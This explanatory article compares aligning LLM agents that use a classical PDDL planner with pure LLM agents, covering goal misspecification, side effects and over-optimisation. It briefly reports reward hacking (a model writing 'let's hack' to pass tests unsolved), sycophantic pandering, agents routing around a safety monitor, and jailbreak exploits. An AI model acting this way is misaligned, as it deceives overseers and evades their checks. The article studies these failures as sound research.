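# Aligning agents that pair a language model with an explicit planner, compared with agents that are language models alone

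## The two kinds of agent and what aligning them requires

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions (running commands, sending messages, buying things, moving a robot's arm) with little step-by-step direction from a person. Most agents in use today are built around a large language model, and in many of them that model makes every choice. In others the model only supplies ideas, descriptions or sentences, while a separate program searches through possible courses of action, checks them against rules or picks the one to carry out. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, see both an advantage and a risk in using a separate planner. Anyone can read the goal it works from, but it searches for whatever satisfies that goal as written, so a mistake in the wording can lead it to harmful actions.

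### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, which developers set by training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes, producing a base model that can plausibly continue almost any text. In post-training, they refine this model by showing it examples of the behaviour they want and by reinforcement learning, which means scoring its outputs and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come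 from people's judgements of which answers are better or, for mathematics and code, from automatic checks. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

To turn such a model into an agent, developers wrap it in scaffolding, ordinary software that gives the model tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The model reads the task and the record so far and writes the next action. The scaffolding carries the action out, adds the outcome to the record and calls the model again. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, accordingly define an LLM agent as a system that uses an LLM to select and sequence actions from a set of tools. If $t$ is the task, $h_k$ the record after $k$ steps and $\theta$ the weights, the next action is a draw from a probability distribution:

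$$a_{k+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid t, h_k)$$

In a pure LLM agent, the output sampled from the language model determines what the agent does. The model may reason at length first, and it may call tools, even a planning program, as long as it can ignore what they return. In a hybrid agent, a language model supplies candidates or descriptions, and a separate program plans, checks or selects.

The formula for a pure LLM agent contains no objective, but the model's weights were shaped by the score used to optimise them in training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives the example of a chatbot that learns to pander to its users' opinions because training rewarded answers that users approved of. It also cites an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was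 scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. A pure LLM agent is therefore influenced by an objective applied during training, whereas a hybrid agent also has a goal stored in a file while it runs.

### What a classical planner does

Automated planning is much older than language models. A planner is an algorithm that takes a description of the world, a starting state and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. These descriptions are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which a committee drew up for a planning competition in 1998. In the original manual, *PDDL*, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote that they meant the language to express the "physics" of a domain: which facts can hold, which actions are possible and what each action changes.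 They deliberately left out advice about which actions to use for which goals.

Take a household robot with one arm, in a home with a kitchen and a lounge. It can move between rooms, pick an object up and put it down. In PDDL the action of picking something up looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?thing ?room)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?room)
                     (thing-in ?thing ?room)
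                     (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?thing)
               (not (hand-empty))
               (not (thing-in ?thing ?room))))
```

The words with question marks are blanks that the planner fills with particular objects and rooms. The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action is possible: the robot and the object are in the same room, and the hand is free. The effects are the facts that change. Robohub's *task planning in robotics*, a tutorial, uses nearly the same action for a mobile robot. The definition belongs in a domain file, which serves for every task in that home. A second file, the problem file, describes one task:

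```
(:init (robot-in kitchen) (thing-in cup lounge) (hand-empty))
(:goal (thing-in cup kitchen))
```

The shortest plan has four steps: move to the lounge, pick up the cup, move to the kitchen, and put the cup down. The last step is necessary because picking up the cup deletes the fact that it is in the lounge without adding a new location. While the robot holds the cup, the cup is formally in no room, so carrying it into the kitchen does not satisfy the goal. People who write PDDL have to think through every action in this much detail.

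With two rooms and one cup there are only six possible states, since the robot is in one of two rooms and the cup is in either room or in the robot's hand. With $n$ rooms and $m$ movable objects there are $n^m(n+m)$ states, or $3 \times 10^{21}$ for ten rooms and twenty objects. Planners cannot visit them all, so they search by estimating how far states are from the goal and exploring the ones that seem closest first.

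Three conventions in this notation matter for alignment. Any fact missing from the initial state counts as false. Any fact that an action's effects do not mention stays as it was, as Ghallab and colleagues specify. And the planner ignores whatever the goal leaves out. Helmert's lecture slides, *An Introduction to PDDL*, give a goal in which four balls must end up in the second room and add, "Everything else we don't care about." Our robot's domain has no fact for whether the cup is full of hot tea, so a planner treats a full cup like an empty one. This omission misspecifies the world model, which is the description of states, actions and consequences. A goal naming the wrong cup would misspecify the objective, and the plan could be formally perfect in either case.

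"Formally perfect" here means sound and complete. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid under the description, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A separate program, called a verifier, can test any plan by stepping through it, checking each action's preconditions and then the goal. Soundness is always relative to the description, so proving that a plan is valid doesn't show that carrying it out will produce the tea.

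Language models offer neither guarantee, and for some years they were also bad at planning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that LLMs cannot plan by themselves, reporting that only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best model in their tests, ran without errors and reached the goal. That finding is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models and classical planners 360 newly generated tasks from eight domains, and checked every LLM plan with a verifier. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, solved 245 tasks, while the strongest classical planner solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per task. Gemini still solved 231 when every meaningful name was replaced with a random string, which prevented it from relying on the meanings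 of words like "truck". GPT-3.5, several generations older, had solved none.

Classical planners are still clearly better than LLMs at finding the shortest plan, and they often need only seconds on a single processor core where an LLM needs a cluster of specialised chips. But the old argument for a hybrid agent, that a language model cannot plan on its own, is now weak. A designer who adds a planner today has to justify it by savings in computation, formal guarantees or alignment.

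### Four ways of joining the two

Suppose the owner tells the household robot to clear the cup away. A hybrid agent could handle the request in at least four ways, which differ in what finally determines the robot's actions.

The language model can act as a translator, turning the request into a PDDL goal and sometimes writing the action descriptions as well. LLM+P, a system from 2023, is the best-known example. The planner chooses every action, but the model has already set the goal. If the model wrongly writes that the cup should be in the lounge, the robot gets a valid plan for the wrong outcome. *TESS* (2026), a paper on planning for robots and other embodied agents, notes that most methods of this family are still largely confined to small classical problems and struggle when there are many objects.

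In a second design, the model writes the whole plan and a verifier checks it. The verifier either accepts the plan or sends it back, perhaps with a list of faults, for the model to try again. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a general scheme of this type, LLM-Modulo, partly because they thought language models could do more than translation. The model still chooses the actions, but the verifier can reject them. The verifier cannot favor a considerate plan over a clumsy one if both satisfy the rules, and if the model never produces an acceptable plan, the robot does nothing. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that completeness depends on the model's ability to generate the relevant candidates.

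The program behind the proposer can also be a learned scorer, a trained model that gives each candidate a number. The language model drafts $N$ candidates, $a_1$ to $a_N$, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score $S$:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, \dots, a_N\}} S(a)$$

The scorer makes the final choice among plans that the language model wrote. Unlike a verifier, which can reject every plan, the rule above always selects one, even if all of them are bad. The scorer's standard is also learned in training, so nobody can read it directly as they could a PDDL goal. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, is an early example of a related approach. Kambhampati and colleagues describe it as filtering the language model's suggested actions with the help of a simulator.

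In the remaining arrangement, the planner decides what to do and the language model communicates it, as in Cicero, the agent that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Our robot's planner might leave the cup until it has finished another job, and the model would explain the delay to the owner. The planner chooses the physical actions, but the model's words are actions too, because a promise to be back in five minutes changes what the owner does next. Final control over what the agent does is therefore split between the two parts.

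Real systems mix these designs. The LLM-Modulo proposal also uses the language model to translate plans into the formats its verifiers need and to help human experts write the world model. The line between pure and hybrid agents is also blurred, and the important difference is how much of the decision the separate program controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that commercial LLM products often come with a filter that blocks harmful outputs. An agent whose every action must pass a filter of fixed rules is already a simple case of a proposer with a verifier.

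### What "easier to align" means

Under a common definition, an AI is aligned if its goals, values and behaviour are consistent with what its makers or operators intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, and that much research therefore uses the narrower definition of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A hybrid agent complicates this because its planner does have an explicit goal, which may or may not be the goal of the whole agent.

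"Easier to align" is too coarse a phrase to settle by argument. It breaks into four questions:

1. Can people state the right objective?
2. Does the system pursue that objective in situations its makers did not foresee?
3. Can outsiders read what the system is pursuing?
4. Can people enforce limits on what it does?

They roughly follow the order of the Singapore document, which borrows from safety engineering and covers specification, design, verification and then control. An agent can do well on one and badly on another.

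Engineers distinguish between specification, which is writing down the desired behaviour, and validation, which is making sure that what they wrote meets people's needs. A PDDL goal is exact, but it can include only facts for which someone has defined a symbol. Developers of pure LLM agents write their specifications in ordinary language, in published documents that some of them call constitutions. Such a document can cover anything, but it is vague about where acceptable behaviour ends. Neither form helps when the user's preferences are incomplete or still changing.

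The two kinds of agent can fail differently in new situations. A planner in a new house will pursue the same goal as literally as before, but its world model may be wrong about whether a door is locked or a cup is full. With an LLM, the learned behaviour itself may fail. The Singapore document cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 production AI systems, and it adds that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they run as agents than when they run as chatbots. A hybrid agent is also vulnerable, since a language model still reads the request.

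The explicit design seems strongest in letting people see what the system pursues, because they can read its goal, world model and plan. An outsider can learn very little directly from an LLM's weights. The chain of thought is readable, but it is a reliable guide only to the extent that it reflects what drives the action. Even for the hybrid agent, a readable goal explains only the decisions that the planner made.

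Limits, finally, need three things that Dantas and colleagues treat as separate problems: someone must express the rule formally, a program must determine whether a plan obeys it, and something must happen when it does not. They write rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. For the household robot one such rule might be

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{holding-knife} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{in-nursery})$$

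where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step". A robot that never moves, starting empty-handed, obeys this rule perfectly. For that reason Dantas and colleagues favour a measure that they call the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly *and* without breaking the rule. The two can come far apart. In the one study they found that measured this directly, a monitor blocked most of the individual unsafe actions and very few tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents looked for other unsafe routes. The result comes from a single test environment, so the exact size of the gap may not carry over to others.

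### Two opposing intuitions

The first argument for the hybrid agent is that people can correct an explicit goal. If the robot's problem file omits something important, a person who reads it can spot the gap before the robot moves, add a line and run the planner again. A sound planner will then return only plans that satisfy the new line too. Changing what a pure LLM agent aims at means rewriting its instructions and hoping that the model gives them the right weight, or retraining it and testing for side effects. Sheth, Pallagani and Roy (2024), in *Neurosymbolic AI for Enhancing Instructability in Generative AI*, proposed adding a symbolic planner and an explicit record of the current state so that LLMs would follow complex instructions more reliably, but they did not test the design experimentally. Dantas and colleagues recommend that teams put specifications under version control, test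 them and have colleagues review them, as they would with any important code. Colleagues probably could not review a pure LLM agent's dispositions in the same way, because these are spread across billions of weights.

The opposing intuition is that an explicit optimiser follows a flawed goal to the letter. In an example from the 1998 PDDL manual, a briefcase is at home with a paycheck inside it. The owner wants the briefcase and a dictionary at the office and the paycheck left at home, and the goal has a clause for each. The shortest plan is to take the paycheck out, put the dictionary in and move the briefcase. If the clause about the paycheck is deleted, the shortest plan loses its first step and the paycheck goes to the office. The planner has worked correctly both times. A stronger planner with more actions available would find more ways to satisfy the written clauses at the expense of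 things the goal leaves out, and nobody can write a clause for everything they would mind losing. On this view, a language model is safer to begin with because it has learned from human writing what people ordinarily do and leave alone, which makes destructive shortcuts improbable even before anyone forbids them. It is uncertain how much of that protection survives reinforcement learning, since some language models pander to users and some language-model agents exploit their own tests.

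## Turning a request into a formal goal

In a hybrid agent whose language model acts as translator, the model writes the planner's goal from whatever the user said. The planner can then follow that goal exactly, even if it is flawed.

### The LLM+P pipeline

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built the standard version of this design in *LLM+P*. A human expert supplies the domain file and one example of an English task description paired with its problem file. The language model then turns the user's description of a task into a problem file. A classical planner finds a plan, and either the language model translates it into English or the robot's own software carries it out.

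In a demonstration on a real home robot, the user asked it to move a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and to throw away an empty soup can from the side table. The model produced this goal, with an instruction to keep the total travel cost low:

```
(:goal (and (at mustard-bottle pantry)
            (at soup-can recycle-bin)))
```

The planner found a plan with a cost of 22, in which the robot carries the bottle as far as the side table, sets it down, throws away the can and picks the bottle up again. GPT-4, planning without help, had the robot take the bottle to the pantry first and then go back for the can, at a cost of 31.

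Liu and colleagues also ran the pipeline with GPT-4 on seven standard planning domains. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm restacks blocks, the pipeline solved 90% of the tasks, while GPT-4 alone gave a correct plan for 30%. Without the worked example, the pipeline solved nothing in any domain. With it, most failures came from faulty problem files, such as one that left out the facts connecting neighbouring floor tiles. Such a mistake is fairly harmless because the planner finds no plan and the robot stays where it is.

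The request about the mustard bottle was also more complete than most requests people make of each other. The user named both objects and said where the bottle should go, so the model could translate it almost word for word.

### Clearing the table

Suppose a dirty plate and a vase of flowers are standing on a table, and the owner of the household robot says, "Clear the table." The domain file now needs surfaces as well as rooms. Let the robot go to a surface, pick a thing up from it, put a thing on it, or drop whatever it is holding:

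```
(:action drop
  :parameters (?thing)
  :precondition (holding ?thing)
  :effect (and (on-floor ?thing)
               (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?thing))))
```

The language model interprets the request as "nothing is on the table" and writes:

```
(:goal (and (not (on plate table))
            (not (on vase table))
            (hand-empty)))
```

The last clause prevents the robot from finishing with the vase still in its gripper. If the robot starts at the table, the shortest plan has four steps: pick up the plate, drop it, pick up the vase, and drop it. Carrying both objects to another surface would take seven steps, because a robot with one arm has to come back for the second. A planner looking for the shortest plan therefore returns the four-step one. The language model might then truthfully tell the owner that the robot will take the plate and the vase off the table.

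The owner can repair the goal by adding `(not (on-floor plate))` and `(not (on-floor vase))`. Dropping things no longer satisfies it, and the shortest plan grows to seven steps. But if the sink, the shelf and the stove are each one move away, there are nine equally short ways to distribute the two objects among them, and the goal allows the robot to leave the vase on the stove. The owner could also specify that the plate goes in the sink and the vase on the shelf, but that still doesn't specify whether the robot must carry the vase upright or whether the shelf must be out of a toddler's reach. The clause about the vase may even have been wrong from the start, since many people who ask for a cleared table after dinner want the dishes gone and the flowers left alone.

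### Why a planner cannot supply the missing wish

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, define the problem exactly. Let $G^H$ be the set of facts that a person states as the goal, and $G^*$ the set of facts that the person really wants, including absences such as "the vase is not on the floor". Let $T(\pi, I)$ be the facts that hold after the robot carries out plan $\pi$ from starting state $I$. The stated goal is misaligned if there is a plan $\pi$ with

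$$T(\pi, I) \supseteq G^{H} \quad\text{but}\quad T(\pi, I) \not\supseteq G^{*}$$

The four-step plan is such a $\pi$. The planner receives only $G^H$, so two owners who want different things but write the same goal will get the same plan. A better planner would not help, because its input would still lack the information that distinguishes the two owners.

A language model can add unstated requirements to a formal goal because its training on human writing has taught it that people value vases and that dirty plates go in the sink. In a hybrid agent, the model writes the goal before the planner has found a plan, so it protects the vase only if it anticipates that dropping things will be a shortcut. A pure LLM agent chooses one action at a time, so it can still decide to put the vase on the shelf after picking it up. But the owner of a hybrid agent can read the goal and correct it before the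 agent acts.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested how well language models guess the unstated parts of a human's goal. They took 500 standard planning problems and randomly removed one to five facts from the goal given to the robot. The models had to name the full goal from the shortened goal, the plan the human expected, and the differences between the human's beliefs about the starting state and the truth. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest model tested, recovered 75% of the hidden facts in the best domain and 44% in Blocksworld. It recovered exactly the hidden set in 56% of the problems in the best domain and 27% in Blocksworld. It added goals the human did not have in a quarter of its Blocksworld answers, and Mistral-Small-24B did so in 82% of them.

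These are mid-sized open models, well behind the best ones. The random deletions also made the test unlike daily life, because knowing what people usually want does little to help a model guess which block was randomly left out. A model should find it easier to guess that an owner wants the vase kept intact. The invented goals are still a concern, because an extra clause can make the robot do something nobody requested or leave it with no plan.

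### How well language models translate

A translation can fail in three ways. The file may not parse, for instance because a bracket is missing. It may parse but have no solution, like a goal that requires the vase to be in two places at once. Or the planner may solve it but produce a result the user did not ask for. Running a planner catches many errors of the first two kinds, but it does not detect a wrong goal that has a solution. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists undeclared objects, inconsistent use of predicates (the symbols for facts) and incomplete starting facts among the faults that running a planner reliably exposes.

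*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measures this third kind of error with a program that tests whether two problem files describe the same task. The program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds every fact the goal implies, and checks whether the two graphs match, ignoring object names. On the paper's benchmark of block-stacking, ball-carrying and tile-painting tasks, 96.1% of the files GPT-4o wrote could be parsed and 94.4% could be solved, but only 24.8% were correct.

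Dantas and colleagues rely partly on that figure when they call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. They quote a range of 24.8% to 34.2%, and the upper end comes from a small model that Zuo and colleagues had trained for the task. But many of the errors came from declaring types for objects in domains that had no types, which the models did apparently from habit and which had little to do with misunderstanding a request. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this fault.

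Newer models have nearly closed the gap. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on about 60 Planetarium problems each, allowing up to two rounds of repair after automatic feedback.

| Model | Study | Can be parsed | Can be solved | Means what was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zuo and colleagues | 96.1% | 94.4% | 24.8% |
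| GPT-4.1-mini | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The repairs explain little of the improvement, since GPT-5.5 scored the same 93.2% on its first attempt and Opus 4.7 scored 96.7%. Results are less clear for PDDL 2.1, which adds numbers and durations to the language. Between 93% and 100% of the two newer models' PDDL 2.1 files passed every automatic check, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. Some of the mismatches are probably harmless, because two different files can describe the same task, but Rosa and colleagues had no test for whether files in these domains were equivalent in meaning.

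Less capable models still have trouble at the first level. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), where the language model also writes the domain file, DeepSeek v4 Flash produced files that led to workable plans for 89.6% of the problems, while Llama 4 Scout wrote PDDL without syntax errors only 6.6% of the time.

All these benchmarks use complete descriptions, a limitation that matters more for alignment than the scores do. A typical Planetarium text states where every block is and where every block should end up. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can translate what somebody has said, but not that it can infer requirements they left out, such as not breaking the vase.

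Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used goals closer to ordinary speech. They collected 90 informal goals from employees of a company that uses planners to test video games, and most of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL. Half could not be expressed in the domain provided, and the prompt told the models to say so when this happened. Six models from 2025 handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly, with a single syntax error in 540 answers. But each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. An earlier prompt, without examples of inexpressible goals, had produced many more of these errors. This kind of error is more worrying for alignment because the user gets a valid plan for a different goal, with no sign that the goal was changed.

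### Effects that nobody mentioned

A vase that a robot breaks while clearing a table is a stock example of a negative side effect, an unwanted result that an agent causes in addition to the intended one. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, sort such effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and whether the effect prevents the agent from finishing its task. Breaking the vase is irreversible but doesn't stop the robot from clearing the table, so a test of task success alone won't detect it. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that designers have difficulty identifying effects of this type in advance.

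They also point out that side effects can occur even when the goal is fine. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. Everyone wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe one remedy, which lets the agent do its main task somewhat less efficiently, up to a limit called the slack, in order to cause less damage. For the cleared table, a slack of three steps is enough to make the seven-step plan acceptable. However, the agent learns from feedback which effects are bad, so someone has to tell it not to break vases, perhaps after it has already broken one. Other methods penalise any departure from a baseline, such as the state in which the agent found the room. These don't need a list of objects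 to protect, but they may penalise changes that the user doesn't mind or even asked for, such as clearing the table. Most of these methods also depend on how the agent represents the world, so they can't penalise breaking a vase if no symbol distinguishes a whole vase from a broken one.

Forgetfulness is only one reason people leave out conditions that matter to them. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that users choose a goal by imagining what the robot will do with it, and that they often imagine wrongly. In their example, a user asks for a cup of tea and expects the robot to use the good leaves. The robot's shortest plan instead uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. The request would have been complete if the robot made tea the way the user imagined.

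A later paper, *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), extends the argument to reward functions, which give numerical scores to outcomes or actions. A supervisor wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed up which switch does what. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor will send the robot to the unsafe state, so there may be no single "true" objective for the robot to recover. The list of states that the supervisor expects the robot to reach or avoid can still carry over from the supervisor's picture to the real world. People also omit outcomes that they think are impossible. For example, an owner who believes that the robot cannot let go of an object in mid-air will not write a rule against dropping things on the floor.

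### When to ask the user first

An agent can ask the user about conditions the request leaves out, but only some questions help. Mechergui and Sreedharan explain that asking "Are you sure that is all you want?" is bound to fail, because users cannot list conditions they have never thought of. For example, people who ask for tea don't specify that it should be made with water. Asking about a particular fact, such as whether the user would mind tea made without water, gets an informative answer.

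Since there may be dozens of such facts, their algorithm tries to ask about as few as possible. It works out the final state the user expects from the plan they had in mind, then checks whether the robot can bring about everything in that state by its own means. If it can, reaching that state satisfies the true goal, whatever that goal is, so the robot asks nothing. This happened in 13 of 25 test problems. In the worst case, the robot asked an average of about 29 questions out of a possible 55, which few users would tolerate. The method also assumes that the robot knows what the user believes about it, which real robots seldom do.

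Another approach, which Saisubramanian and colleagues credit to Zhang, Durfee and Singh, needs no model of the user's beliefs. The agent treats every feature it is unsure about as locked and looks for a plan that changes none of them. It asks for permission only if there is no such plan. If "nothing ends up on the floor" is the only lock, the household robot finds the seven-step plan and carries it out without asking. If the position of the vase is locked too, no plan clears the table, so the robot has to ask whether it may move the vase. More recent systems also choose what to ask about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, a robot identifies which features of a task its training examples left unclear and asks for explanations of them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that choosing feedback selectively reduced side effects in four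 simulated domains.

None of the language models that Sikes and Sreedharan tested asked the user any questions unprompted. When instructed to ask, with another language model playing the user, they identified the hidden goals much better in some domains.

Asking works less well when users don't yet know what they would accept. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, studied requests that were too strict, such as one for restaurants rated at least 3.8 from a traveller who would happily take a lower rating at half the price. They simulated users with hidden preferences and checked the simulation with 20 people, most of whom agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios. In the other scenario, the people split evenly. With the written conditions alone, a planner delivered an acceptable plan in 12% of travel tasks. Adding one correct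 trade-off raised this to 55%, while deleting all the stated preferences lowered it to 8%, because the planner then had too many bad plans to choose from.

Current agents mostly asked these users about their preferences and recovered few of the plans that the request had wrongly excluded. Showing users concrete plans instead, with the same model and number of interactions, improved the match between the written conditions and the acceptable plans by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Seeing a plan would also help the owner of the vase. A general question about tidying preferences might never bring up the floor, but a four-line plan that includes "drop the vase" would do so immediately, as long as the language model doesn't obscure that line when it puts the plan into words.

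### Using the planner as a safety device

Liu and colleagues wanted correct plans, but a post on an online AI alignment forum cited their results in support of a more ambitious goal, safe agents. Its author argued that tuning an opaque language model never makes it safe, citing the steady supply of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The author proposed using the model only to translate the environment into a planning language, while a classical planner would decide what to do. Safety would come either from hard constraints on the planner that formally defined not harming humans, or from sentiment analysis of each step in the plan.

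Seth Herd, who works on the alignment of agents built around language models, doubted that anyone could strictly formalise "not harming humans". Herd expected developers to write rules of behaviour in natural language instead. The system would review its own plans against those rules, and people using AI tools would review the plans again.

In the household robot example, the formal definition rules out only the harms listed in the action descriptions. The constraint takes one line, `(not (harmed owner))`, and a sound planner will never return a plan that violates it under the description it has. But `drop`, as defined above, does not include harm among its effects. Somebody would have to add harm to the effects of every action, for every circumstance in which it might occur, including a vase that shatters near bare feet. This moves the difficulty of defining harm from the goal into the world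 model, where mistakes in the action descriptions are a separate problem. Sentiment analysis would not obviously help either, since "put the vase on the floor" is a neutral sentence.

The post also offers little evidence. Liu and colleagues measured whether plans reached their stated goals but did not measure harm. The author also hoped that dividing the work would allow smaller models that people can interpret more easily, but the syntax failures in *PDDLCoder* suggest that using smaller models would make translation somewhat less accurate.

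Herd's alternative also has a weakness, because it hands much of the judgement back to a language model. Rosa and colleagues used a language model as a critic to decide whether PDDL files matched their descriptions. When they checked 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13, and the critic had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files. A stronger critic would presumably do better, but its verdicts still wouldn't be guaranteed to be correct.

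Herd's objection seems right about harm in general, but it does not rule out narrower prohibitions. A person can precisely specify that nothing may end up on the floor, and a planner can enforce that rule as far as its action descriptions are accurate. However, such rules cover only the dangers someone anticipated.

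## What search does to a flawed objective

The household robot needs only a small search to find that dropping the vase clears the table. A planner with more actions to combine and more computing time finds better ways to satisfy a good objective, but it also finds more plans that exploit mistakes in a flawed one. Over-optimisation means searching so hard for plans that satisfy the written objective that the results get worse by the standard people care about. Most of the theory concerns agents that rank plans by a numerical score.

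### How choosing the highest score selects for error

Suppose a scorer gives each plan $a$ a number $S(a)$, which is the plan's true value to the user, $V(a)$, plus an error, $E(a)$:

$$S(a) = V(a) + E(a)$$

A plan can score highest because it is very good, because its score has a large error in its favour, or both. Even if the errors average zero over all plans, the winning plans will be overrated on average. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

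Overestimating the highest-scoring plan does no harm by itself. If the true value $V$ and the scoring error $E$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a plan's true value is on average half its score. The best of 10 plans then has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09, while the best of 1,000 has averages of 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between score and true value more than doubles, but the user still gains from the extra search because the true value rises too.

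Results get worse when the largest errors are in the scores of bad plans. Suppose one plan in a thousand exploits a loophole and scores 10 despite a true value of −5, while the rest behave as before.

| Plans compared | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 8.01 | −2.32 |

With the same scorer in every row, comparing 100 plans is slightly better than comparing 10, but comparing 1,000 is much worse than picking a plan at random. Someone who tested the scorer on 100 random plans would have a 90% chance of never seeing the loophole.

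### Objectives that omit something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions, leaving anything a person values out of a robot's objective eventually harms that person. In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes that the person values, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot's proxy utility depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

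Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and limited resources mean that their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, which gives a utility of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, utility first rises to 20, with all four attributes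 at 5. Up to this point, the designers would see both the proxy and the real results improving. If the attributes can fall as low as zero, utility then drops to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that optimisation eventually reduced utility whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

For any level of utility, however low, the second theorem gives two conditions under which fully optimising the proxy will push the person down to that level or below. The first is that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each extra unit of an attribute matters less and less to the person relative to the resources it uses, and some further technical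 conditions are met. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value.

The theorem holds for any optimisation algorithm, but it does not establish how much optimisation is needed before harm begins. It also assumes that the robot optimises the proxy to its limit. A classical planner stops once its PDDL goal is true, so it does not keep clearing the table more thoroughly. But it does minimise the length of the plan, and that objective does not account for damage to the vase.

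Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it requires. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot can't be assumed to avoid waste, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Combining the remedies makes the process converge on the best feasible state. Regular updates suit a hybrid agent because its owner can edit the goal file between plans.

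An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something extra. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except that it gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 100 for finishing a job but must then wait a very long time to start another. If the proxy also gives 5 for every moment the robot holds the right tool, the robot gets more reward on average by standing still and holding the tool forever.

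### Best-of-n selection and tree search

The simplest way to search with a learned scorer is best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ candidates from the language model's own distribution, called the reference distribution $r$, and picks the one with the highest score. Sampling from $r$ limits how unusual the agent's behaviour can become. An output can be picked only if it is among the $n$ candidates, so its probability of being picked is at most $n$ times its probability under $r$.

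Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities $p$ and the old ones:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,r) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{r(a)}$$

For best-of-$n$ this is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

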